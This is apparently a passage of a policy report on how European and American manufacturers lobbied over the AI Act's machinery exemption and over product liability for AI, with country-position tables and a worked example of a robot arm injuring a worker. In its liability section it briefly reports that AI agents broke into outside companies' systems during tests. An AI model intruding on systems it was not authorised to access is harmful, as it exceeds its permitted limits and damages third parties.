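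The exemption may even have left machine builders with less legal help in dealing with suppliers. Article 25(4) of the Act, which requires suppliers to agree in writing on the help they will give, no longer applies to AI in machinery, and it is not on the list of articles that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. In the same law, the EU introduced fines for breaking Article 25(4). A medical device maker therefore has a stronger legal position with its AI supplier than a forklift maker.

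The forklift maker still has some protection. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and a supplier that sells finished safety software separately must itself get the software through the machinery assessment. The gap concerns suppliers of more specialised models, such as an image-recognition model that the forklift maker turns into a braking system. If machine builders had valued Article 25(4) as much as the placement claim implies, VDMA would probably have asked to keep it.

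One possible reason for their restraint is that manufacturers and model developers increasingly have the same interests. Mistral signed both the 2025 and 2026 letters alongside large manufacturers, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. In their May 2026 letter, the chief executives treated the loss of Europe's technological sovereignty as an existential danger. A manufacturer that fears depending on American or Chinese models has a reason to want European developers to succeed, even if lighter duties on those developers leave it with less information about their models.

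German industry kept complaining after the machinery exemption. ntv's *Siemens-Chef warnt Brüssel vor KI-Überregulierung* (2026) reports that Busch warned again in August 2026 that too many rules could leave Europe behind its global competitors. BDI said that many sectors still face overlapping requirements, and that the actual relief will depend on how the EU applies the new provisions.

The debate has since moved from exemptions to support for industrial AI. On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a draft strategy to its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The non-binding strategy aims to speed up the use of AI in key sectors by 2030, so that companies move from research to implementation in months instead of years, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026). Snabe said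 Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Bitkom (2026) welcomed the draft the same day and called for concrete implementation.

Siemens has a direct connection to this strategy because Snabe is also its chairman (Bracy, *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*). He advises the Commission without pay until March 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, officials checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him, and he agreed to suspend his seats at two AI suppliers, on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of the software company C3.ai. He kept his position at Siemens, one of the manufacturers that had campaigned for lighter rules.

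## Did other manufacturing economies in the EU side with Germany?

German machine builders got their exemption only because other governments agreed to it, and at first most of those governments refused. During the Omnibus negotiations, all 27 member states had to decide whether to move product laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, out of the Act's direct reach. If industrial structure shaped their positions, the countries with the most manufacturing should have sided with Germany. Because the decision was about the form of the law, it is a better test of whether industrial structure shapes the form of rules a country prefers than of whether it shapes how strict the country wants them to be.

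### Requests in February 2026

The Council began without a proposal for any such transfer. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2026, circulated a first compromise text in January. The explanatory note to that text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), lists no change to how Annex I sorts product laws.

In February, the industry ministers of 13 countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Austria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Portugal and Luxembourg) published the Friends of Industry's *Joint statement on strengthening the competitiveness of European industry* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* gave the number as ten. The ministers wanted realistic deadlines for industrial AI and a clarification of how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. They did not ask to take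 machinery out of the Act, and they wrote that "horizontal issues should be addressed via a central legislative act", although their example was public procurement.

Four of the signatories (Austria, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain) later opposed the transfer. The two positions may be consistent, because a government can want clearer guidance on two laws and still want both to apply. They may also have come from different ministers, since the signatories were industry ministers and digital ministers spoke for some countries on the AI Act.

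Governments were more specific in their written comments that month. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects those of 21 states. Germany asked for a *lex specialis* rule, under which a specific law takes precedence over a general one. A manufacturer would automatically meet an AI Act requirement if it complied with "specific provisions with the same objective" in its sectoral law.

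Spain supported the German request on the condition that the sectoral law contain the requirement "at least at the same level of detail" as the AI Act. The difference matters for a robot's training data, for example. Both laws are meant to make robots safe, so the German wording might have let the data description in the Machinery Regulation count as enough, while the Spanish wording would still have required the AI Act's checks.

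Germany also wanted machinery manufacturers whose quality systems met the Machinery Regulation to be exempt from setting up a separate one for the AI Act, except for risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Finland mentioned a proposal from Orgalim, the European engineering industry's federation, to move all of Section A to Section B. Finland thought this could cut paperwork without losing essential safety requirements, but wanted a discussion first because it would be a shift away from horizontal rules. It did support moving medical devices, as the Commission had proposed in December.

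### Who opposed the transfer

The European Parliament went much further than Germany's February request and proposed moving all of Section A. When member states' ambassadors discussed this on 22 April, the Cypriot Presidency noted "near unanimous opposition" to moving all or even some of the laws, according to its 30 April note to the ambassadors.

Press reports give different lists of countries, partly because they appeared at different times:

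- On 1 April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws*, reported that Germany and Italy backed Parliament. Many others did not want any change, and some were flexible about particular sectors.
- On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. The same day, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, added that they were willing to change which systems count as high-risk.
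- On 5 May, Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement* (2026) named Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents.

These accounts are compatible. Agence Europe gave examples, so a country missing from its list could still have been an opponent, and the Presidency's "near unanimous" could still include two or three dissenters. The countries were also answering slightly different questions. Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, told other ministers on 30 April that only industrial regulation should move out of Section A and the rest should stay, so by then even Germany did not support everything Parliament wanted.

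Press lists can also miss countries. On a different part of the Omnibus, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* named France as the only state explicitly in favour of abolishing a registration duty, but Sweden's written comments from February also supported abolishing it.

France's position on the transfer is unclear. France did not repeat Germany's *lex specialis* request in its February comments on the relevant articles, but press accounts in May placed it on Germany's side. The table below leaves France out because press accounts are weaker evidence than a signed paper.

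### Manufacturing shares and positions

The table lists the nine countries whose positions are clearest. Germany's manufacturing share is the Destatis figure, rounded. The others are approximate shares of value added for the mid-2020s and could be off by a percentage point or two.

| | Position on the transfer | Manufacturing, % of value added | Main regulated engineering sector | That sector's place in Annex I before the Omnibus |
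|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | For | 20 | Cars, then machinery | B, then A |
| Italy | For | 16 | Machinery | A |
| Slovenia | Against | 22 | Cars and car parts | B |
| Slovakia | Against | 20 | Cars | B |
| Hungary | Against | 18 | Cars | B |
| Austria | Against | 17 | Machinery | A |
| Denmark | Against | 17 | Machinery, medical devices | A |
| Netherlands | Against | 12 | Machinery, mainly for chipmaking | A |
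| Spain | Against | 12 | Cars | B |

Manufacturing averages 18 percent of value added in the two supporters, Germany and Italy, and about 17 percent in the seven opponents. This one-point gap is smaller than the likely error in the figures. If positions had nothing to do with manufacturing, a gap at least this large would appear about 40 percent of the time, because 15 of the 36 possible pairs of these nine countries average at least as high as Germany and Italy. Adding France, where manufacturing is about 11 percent of value added, would lower the supporters' average to roughly 16 percent, below that of the opponents.

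Nine cases are just enough to show a very strong relationship. If the two supporters had been the two most industrial countries, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 36. But Slovenia and Slovakia, where manufacturing's share of the economy is about as large as in Germany or larger, were both on the other side. This is good evidence against the idea that manufacturing economies in general want sectoral AI rules, but weaker evidence against a moderate tendency, which might not show up in so few countries.

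The kind of industry may matter more than the amount. Cars were already in Section B, so Slovakia, Hungary and Spain had little to gain from the transfer for their largest engineering industry. Germany and Italy are the EU's two largest machine producers, and machinery was in Section A. But machinery also matters a great deal in Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands, and all three opposed the transfer. The sector explanation fits six of the nine countries, more than manufacturing share does, but I chose it after seeing their positions.

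### Four options for the ambassadors

The Presidency had tried to satisfy Parliament without moving any laws. At the talks on 28 April, it offered a package of six changes:

- The Commission could limit an AI Act duty where a sectoral law already contained a similar AI requirement.
- Guidelines would explain how to combine procedures under the two laws.
- Manufacturers would not have to assess risks that their AI system did not affect.
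- They would keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure.
- Standards bodies would work out where sectoral law needed AI Act requirements to complement it.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of high-risk systems.

The Presidency thought this "very generous" and briefly believed that Parliament was about to accept it. After Parliament refused, the Presidency asked the ambassadors on 30 April how much further they could go. Option A was the same package. Option B gave the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2027 for its decisions on overlapping duties and added quality management to the duties it would have to consider. Option C extended this to Articles 17 to 25, which include the AI supplier's duty to help the maker of a high-risk system. Option D moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

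The final law combined option D with the August 2027 deadline and much of the original package. Germany and Italy could not have forced this through the Council by themselves. A law needs the support of 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, and blocking one normally takes at least four states with more than 35 percent. Germany and Italy together have about 32 percent.

But they had an ally in Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), to which Merz's party belongs. Digital Watch reported that the EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors. Together with the liberal Renew group and the European Conservatives and Reformists, who also wanted cuts, it was close to a majority. According to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026), Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who took part in the negotiations, blamed their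 failure on a "German EPP coup" with the far right. Arba Kokalari, the EPP's Swedish co-negotiator, replied that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act.

The opponents also faced a deadline, because the first high-risk rules were due in August 2026. If they refused to move machinery, they could have lost the delay that many of them wanted.

Party politics divided Germany as well. Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. They argued that exemptions for particular sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, especially for consumers. Both parties govern the same industrial economy, so industrial structure can't explain their disagreement.

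The governments that lost seem to have found the compromise tolerable. When the Council adopted the law in June, Belgium used a statement in the minutes to regret the delay to labels for AI-generated content and the lack of clarity on bias checks, but it did not mention machinery. The Commission said in its own statement that it was "deeply concerned" about its new deadlines. It feared that having to decide on overlaps by August 2027 would turn a continuing task into a one-time exercise.

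### Why industrial countries said no

Some opponents objected to having many sets of AI rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who led Parliament's work on AI, warned that moving everything would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law in Section A. Italy's government supported the transfer, so his opposition again suggests that party mattered.

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain's *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal position paper, makes the same argument about standards. European standards bodies were writing one set of standards for the AI Act, which a company could use for any product. Moving sectoral laws out of the Act would mean starting again for each sector and causing more of the delays that the Omnibus was supposed to deal with. A company that makes both lifts and industrial robots could end up following two sets of AI standards.

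The three governments' alternatives were a single application and assessment under both laws, joint guidelines, an expanded mandate for the standards bodies, and narrow amendments where someone had identified real duplication. These closely resemble the Presidency's package. The opponents were therefore willing to relieve manufacturers of duplicate work, provided the AI Act remained the common framework.

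The three governments also worried about losing protection. Comparing the two laws' requirements for quality systems, they pointed out that the Machinery Regulation does not specify how to manage data and requires a register of complaints where the AI Act requires active monitoring after sale. The criticism about monitoring did not apply to Germany's February wording, which had kept the AI Act's duties on risk management, monitoring and incidents, but the criticism about data did. The final law addressed much of the concern by requiring the Commission to write versions of these duties into machinery law.

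Some opponents of the transfer had already defended the Act. In September 2025, Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia opposed pausing the high-risk rules, according to *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In its February comments, Austria still wanted the rules to apply on the original date, with only the penalties delayed. These countries probably opposed the transfer partly because they preferred stricter rules. Denmark, by contrast, opposed the transfer but welcomed a fixed delay.

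A second explanation is that foreign companies own the car factories. Volkswagen, Kia, Stellantis and Jaguar Land Rover build cars in Slovakia, and Audi, Mercedes-Benz and Suzuki build them in Hungary. As with Mexico's car plants, the owners' headquarters are elsewhere, so the Slovak government probably hears less from their legal departments than the German government does. The plants also buy their robots and presses rather than make them. Companies that use dangerous machines have reason to want someone to check them, as German boiler owners did in the 1860s.

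Ownership can explain at most four of the seven opponents: Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia and Spain. The other three, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands, have large engineering companies of their own. ASML, the leading Dutch company, openly disagreed with its government. It called for the machinery exemption, as did Siemens, according to a news report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Ametic, a Spanish technology association, signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) alongside BDI and Bitkom. Organised industry in these countries had a view that their governments did not adopt. This is a problem for any theory that predicts a country's policy directly from its industries, including one based on where companies have their headquarters.

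The dispute is less useful for judging how strict governments wanted AI rules to be, because supporters of the transfer were sometimes strict on other points. The clearest example is the registration duty that France and Sweden wanted to abolish. It applies to AI used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, when the provider decides that its system isn't high-risk. Germany wanted to keep the duty, arguing that without a register the authorities would not know clearly which potentially high-risk systems were in use. Italy went further and objected to removing the provider's short explanation of its decision from the register.

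So the two governments that most wanted machinery out of the Act's direct scope also defended a transparency duty on AI providers. They may trust their machinery inspectors and standards committees but have no equivalent system for software used in hiring. A simpler explanation is that governments support strict rules where their own manufacturers don't have to pay. Registration costs a machine builder nothing unless it also sells such software, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right.

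## Do European manufacturers want stricter liability for AI?

Liability is a harder test of what manufacturers want than the register is, because they pay for accidents themselves. German manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since 1990, while software companies could argue that code isn't a product. If the placement claim is right, manufacturers should have wanted the EU to close that gap, so that the firms supplying their AI would share the cost of accidents. When the EU closed it in 2024, manufacturers' associations mostly complained.

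### What the new directive changes

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Products sold earlier stay under the old law. The original wording was "after 9 December", which excluded that day, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

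The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as a cloud service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any business. Makers of physical components were already liable under the 1985 directive, so the new rule puts the supplier of a vision model in the same position as the supplier of a brake disc.

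An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But if they show that the claim is plausible, a court can now order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test records. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of accident, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

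If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with the company's files, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. This rule suits machine learning because even the engineers who trained a model often can't say why it failed to detect a particular person. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

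Companies also lose part of an old defence, which let them escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They can no longer use it if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

### A robot arm hits a worker

Suppose a German company sells a packaging plant a robot arm in January 2027, with a vision model it bought from a software firm. The model fails to recognise a worker in dark overalls, and the arm breaks her shoulder. Her treatment and pension cost €150,000, and she is entitled to another €50,000 for pain and suffering.

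The statutory accident insurer, which German employers fund, pays the €150,000 first. It then takes over that part of the worker's claim and can pursue whoever is liable. German law generally protects her employer from being sued over an accident at work, so the insurer and the worker will seek compensation from the companies behind the arm.

The claimants can demand the full €200,000 from either the arm maker or the model supplier, because the directive makes both liable for the whole amount if the model was defective. They will probably choose the arm maker, because its name is on the machine and it is liable for the whole arm, including parts it bought from others. The claimants would need to show only that the arm was unsafe, not which part failed.

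The arm maker can then try to recover money from the supplier under national law. German law divides the loss mainly by how much each company contributed to it. If a court attributed 70 percent of the loss to the model, the arm maker would recover €140,000 and bear €60,000 itself.

The arm maker could bear more of the loss for several reasons. The supplier isn't liable if the defect came from the arm's design or the arm maker's instructions, for example if the arm maker put a model meant for bright rooms into a machine for dim warehouses. The directive also lets a small software firm agree with its customer in advance that the customer won't seek reimbursement. How far a larger supplier can limit its liability by contract depends on national law, and German courts review standard terms between businesses.

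Proof is another problem. The directive's presumptions are for injured people, so the arm maker would probably have to prove the model's defect under ordinary national rules. A court could presume that the arm was defective because nobody can explain the model, and the arm maker could then lose its claim against the supplier for the same reason. The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing on the help they will give, which would be useful here, but that duty no longer covers machinery.

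An identical arm sold in November 2026 would come under the old law:

| | Arm sold in November 2026 | Arm sold in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |
| Model supplier | Disputed, because software might not count as a product | Strictly liable if the model is defective |
| Evidence | The worker proves the defect, usually without the maker's files | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect |
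| An update after sale makes the vision worse | The maker can argue that the arm was safe when sold | The maker answers for updates under its control |
| Cap on injury claims from one defect | €85 million | None |

Under the old law, the arm maker's chance of recovering money from the supplier depended heavily on their contract. The new law helps the arm maker by making the supplier directly liable to the worker too, but it also makes it easier for the worker to win against the arm maker.

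### What the associations told the German government

The German justice ministry published a draft law to implement the directive in September 2025. The Bundestag passed the law in October 2026, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). It is the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989.

VDMA told the ministry in October 2025 that it would comment only on points Germany could still change, but that its basic objections from the EU negotiations still stood. It objected above all to the new evidence rules and to the "enormous" widening of what counts as a product. The wider definition makes AI suppliers liable, so VDMA's objection is fairly direct evidence against the placement claim, and VDMA is the association that the claim should fit best.

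VDMA welcomed the decision not to go beyond EU requirements and to keep the development-risk defence in the draft. The defence, which VDMA called absolutely necessary, frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have known of the defect. An AI company might use it by arguing that no test then known would have revealed a model's weakness.

Most of VDMA's other requests would make it harder for claimants to obtain a company's files. Under the draft, a court could order disclosure if there was some probability that the claim was justified. VDMA wanted to raise that threshold to a better than even chance, based on proven facts. It also asked for protection for a company's correspondence with its lawyers. It proposed limiting the presumption for complex cases to those in which the court needs an expert witness. A court would need one in almost any dispute about a vision model, so this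 limit would have given makers of machines with AI little protection.

The carmakers' association, VDA, came closer to the placement claim. Many drivers connect other companies' apps and services to their cars, and a carmaker can be liable for software that others add with its consent. VDA asked the government to state that a carmaker doesn't consent merely by making a connection possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid one. The app's developer alone would then be liable for the app. But VDA also wanted a narrower definition of software and an exemption for harm caused by the injured person's failure to install an update.

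BDI was very critical of the directive as a whole. It objected to the wider scope, the evidence rules and the loss of the liability cap, and it warned of a new culture of commercial lawsuits. A lawyer's presentation for BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, raised a similar fear of mass claims funded by outside investors, though this was the speaker's view rather than the association's formal position.

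The software industry was hardly more hostile to the reform than the manufacturers. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025), the internet industry association eco began by welcoming the reform for making liability rules more uniform across Europe, then criticised the lack of definitions for "software" and "AI", the liability of online platforms and the risk to trade secrets. The welcome may be mostly politeness, but VDMA did not welcome the wider scope at all. In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), Bitkom asked for the draft's wording on modified products to be brought closer to the directive's.

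Insurers sided with the manufacturers. According to GDV's *Stellungnahme zu dem Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the directive clearly shifts the balance against manufacturers, and German and European insurers had criticised it as excessive. Stricter liability should eventually let insurers sell more cover, but they first have to price claims without a record of past losses.

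*Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), the transcript of a Bundestag committee's April 2026 hearing with seven experts, includes the clearest business-side case for covering AI. Rupert Bellinghausen, who has defended companies in product liability cases for 30 years but was speaking for the German Bar Association, said he saw no reason why AI applications should carry less liability than hardware. He also supported presumptions that make proof easier for claimants where AI is involved, because they can't look inside it, but he worried about the same presumptions in other cases. For example, if someone's artificial hip fails after they have run marathons, the manufacturer may struggle to show that the hip wasn't to blame.

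Julian Kulaga of DIHK, which represents all of German business, focused on trade secrets. He argued that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to see a company's files, and that the maximum fine of €100,000 for misusing them might not deter it. His examples included the source code of start-ups that combine AI with robotics, so he was defending both AI developers and manufacturers.

Consumer groups were the law's main supporters. Gabriele Bernhardt, of the consumer advice centre in Baden-Württemberg, called the reform overdue. She particularly welcomed the chance to claim against platforms and EU representatives when a foreign manufacturer can't be found, and wanted those representatives to have enough money to pay claims. One might have expected German manufacturers to support this point loudly, since it burdens foreign rivals who currently escape liability.

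### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the new Product Liability Directive. The Product Liability Directive helps people who suffer injury or damage to private property. It doesn't help a company whose equipment is damaged by a robot arm, or a job applicant rejected by hiring software because of her sex. They have to sue under other national laws and usually show that someone was at fault.

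The second directive would still have required fault, but it would have made it easier to prove that the fault caused the AI's error. Suppose the arm destroys a measuring device that belongs to the plant, and the plant shows that the arm maker never checked its training data as the AI Act required. The plant would normally also have to prove that this failure led to the vision model's mistake. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed the connection if it was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. The Commission left strict liability for AI operators and compulsory insurance to a later review.

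The proposal was a poor way for machine builders to shift costs to suppliers. Its disclosure rules applied to providers and users of high-risk systems, and a machine builder that sold such a system in its own machine would normally have counted as the provider. It would have faced claims from business customers that it could otherwise have fended off, and the proposal gave it no new way to recover money from a firm that supplied only the model.

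The proposed AI Liability Directive had support on the centre-right as well as the left. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who led the European Parliament's work on it, said that dropping it would benefit big technology companies. The consumer organisation BEUC had wanted something stronger, because consumers would still have had to prove fault. Critics called the proposal premature, according to heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (2026). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

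VDMA and VDA didn't mention the withdrawn proposal in their submissions later that year. This is weak evidence because the ministry hadn't asked about it, but neither association used its submission to ask for separate rules on AI developers. In its comments on the German bill, DIHK (2026) cited the governing coalition's promise to examine whether the EU should adapt its liability rules for AI.

The question of AI liability returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate on 22 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari of the EPP replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Act gives injured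 people no right to compensation, however, so it can't replace a liability law.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended the withdrawal. The debate was mainly between parties and concerned harm caused by AI developers' own agents, which is a different issue from a faulty robot arm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. At least on this narrow point, an AI developer was publicly more open to new liability than the manufacturers' associations.

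### Why manufacturers opposed a rule that could help them

The Product Liability Directive could cost an arm maker money even though it makes the supplier liable. Suppose the company faces ten claims of €200,000 each. Under the old law, four succeed, so it pays €800,000, and it recovers nothing from its supplier. Under the new law, seven succeed because they are easier to prove, so it pays €1.4 million. It is better off only if it recovers more than €600,000 from the supplier, or 43 percent of what it paid. If its contract already let it recover a fifth of its losses under the old law, it would need to recover more than 54 percent under the new one.

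A large manufacturer with good lawyers and contracts might reach that level. A small one that uses a supplier's standard terms probably wouldn't, and small companies make up most of VDMA's industry. The result also depends on how much easier it becomes to win, which nobody will know until courts have decided some cases. Associations tend to oppose costs that are certain to fall on their members when the savings are uncertain.

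Many manufacturers also write software. A machine builder may sell a monitoring app or a cloud service that predicts when parts will wear out, and VDMA has a software section. The wider definition of a product gives these companies a claim against other software developers, but it also makes them liable as developers.

The directive came as a package, so the associations could have opposed it because of the evidence rules while accepting liability for software suppliers. But VDMA attacked the wider definition of a product separately from the evidence rules. A lobby that wanted to share liability with AI suppliers could have welcomed the wider definition and attacked the evidence rules, as Bellinghausen partly did.

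The placement claim therefore fails on liability if it means that manufacturers campaign for strict duties on AI suppliers. VDA's request supports a more defensive version. Carmakers didn't ask for heavier liability for app developers, but they wanted to make sure they wouldn't have to pay for the developers' mistakes.

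## Why does the United States leave so much to the courts, and who wants that for AI?

German manufacturers became strictly liable for defective products in 1990, under an EU directive that governments had spent nine years negotiating. Their American competitors had faced strict liability since the 1960s, when judges created it without a legislative vote. Unlike a court ruling, a long negotiation gives an industry time to ask for caps and defences. For much of the time since, American manufacturers have asked Congress and federal agencies to protect them from lawsuits, and some have succeeded.

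### From a broken wheel to strict liability

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when one of its wooden wheels collapsed and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. Under the older rule, a manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, here the dealer, with exceptions for products such as poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court extended that duty to the foreseeable users of any product that would be dangerous if carelessly made.

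Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick responsible for the finished car, including the parts it had bought, because ordinary tests would have revealed the weak wood in the wheel. He left open whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel maker. A forklift maker that buys a vision model from another company is in much the same position as Buick.

MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. The Supreme Court of California dropped that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a home workshop machine as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak screws. The manufacturer argued that he had reported the injury too late to claim under its warranty. Justice Roger Traynor replied that the warranty didn't matter. He wrote that a manufacturer has to pay if a defect in its product injures someone, because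 injured people are powerless to protect themselves. Traynor had already argued in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that a company can insure against such accidents and spread the cost over all its customers.

In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published the rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under Section 402A, sellers were liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they took all possible care. A Restatement has no legal force of its own, but judges often follow it, and courts in most states had adopted this rule within about a decade.

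Injured Americans also have more reason to sue than injured Germans, whose statutory insurers pay for treatment first. An American without good insurance may have no other source of money. American lawyers often take these cases for about a third of the award, so the client pays nothing in advance. This gives the lawyers a financial interest in lawsuits, much as the TÜV companies have one in inspections, and trial lawyers' associations lobby hard against limits on suing.

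### Agencies that mostly act after the sale

In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it. Carmakers had first offered to set standards themselves, but the federal law at least spared them a different standard in every state.

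The Act preempted state safety standards that differed from the federal ones, but it also provided that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". A carmaker could comply with every federal rule and still lose in court.

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, after a national commission estimated that accidents with household products injured 20 million Americans a year. The agency can set standards, ban products and order recalls, but a company doesn't need its permission to sell a new toaster. In 1981 Congress told the agency to rely on industry's voluntary standards when they would adequately reduce the risk and companies were likely to follow them. This change brought American consumer law closer to the German machine law of 1968.

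Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, such as the one on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which grew out of the 1966 Act, adopted that standard in 2024 for cars built from September 2029. A car must stop by itself without touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The carmaker decides how to check that a new model would pass, then attaches a label certifying that it does. NHTSA buys cars from dealers to test, and if a model fails, the company must repair the cars free of charge.

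In the EU, the same model needs approval before sale. A technical service tests the car, and one approval is valid in every member state. The American system is quicker, but the carmaker gets no official decision to show a jury.

American carmakers sometimes challenge federal standards in court. Their main association challenged the braking rule in January 2025, arguing that carmakers could not meet it with available technology.

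Aircraft and the riskiest medical devices do need federal approval before sale in the United States. Makers of small aircraft and of those devices have also won the strongest protection from lawsuits.

### Federal rules as a shield

American companies delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, based in Wichita, Kansas, stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, some of them over planes that were decades old. Fuel prices and a glut of used planes had also cut sales, so liability may have mattered less than Cessna said. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the plane, or the replacement part at fault, is 18 years old. The limit does not apply if the manufacturer misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the danger.

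Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Dan Glickman, both of Kansas, led the campaign for the law, and Cessna restarted production after it passed. Industrial structure clearly pushed policy toward less liability in this case.

The Supreme Court gave carmakers narrower protection from lawsuits in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord and sued Honda for not installing an airbag. The federal standard deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems and phase them in. The Court held, five to four, that a jury verdict requiring an airbag would conflict with that plan, even though the 1966 Act generally preserved lawsuits. The Court limited this ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A federal standard had let Mazda choose between two kinds of seat belt, but the Court let the lawsuit go ahead because preserving that choice was not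 an important aim of the standard.

Medical device makers have more protection because a 1976 federal law forbids states to impose requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. A Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery, and his lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The Court ruled 8–1 that a jury verdict counts as a state requirement, so the law blocked his claim.

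This shield covers only devices that have been through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) full approval process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. In 1996 the Court had refused the same protection to devices that used a faster route. The FDA spent about 20 hours on each of those, mainly checking that it was equivalent to a device already on sale. Most medical devices that contain AI use the faster route, so their makers can still face ordinary product liability claims.

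A manufacturer can therefore have good reason to want a strict check before sale. Suppose a company expects to pay $12 million in injury claims over a product's lifetime, and a demanding federal approval costs $8 million. If the approval doesn't protect the company from claims, it pays for itself only by preventing two thirds of the accidents. If it also blocks three quarters of the claims, the company saves $9 million and comes out $1 million ahead, even if the approval prevents no accidents. The injured people and their insurers bear that $9 million instead.

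American history gives little support to the idea that engineering industries like liability. Manufacturers campaigned for years for a general federal limit on punitive damages in product cases. Congress passed one in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it. The varieties of capitalism theory predicts that firms in liberal market economies will rely on courts, and American firms do use them for disputes with one another, but they have been much less keen on courts that compensate injured customers.

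### What manufacturers and AI developers asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and it received more than 8,700 comments by mid-March, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI action plan*. In a comment for the National Association of Manufacturers, the country's largest manufacturing association, Crain (2025) argued that existing laws, such as those on workplace safety, probably cover most uses of AI in industry. Crain added that if regulators did need a new rule, it should apply to a specific use of AI and not to the technology itself.

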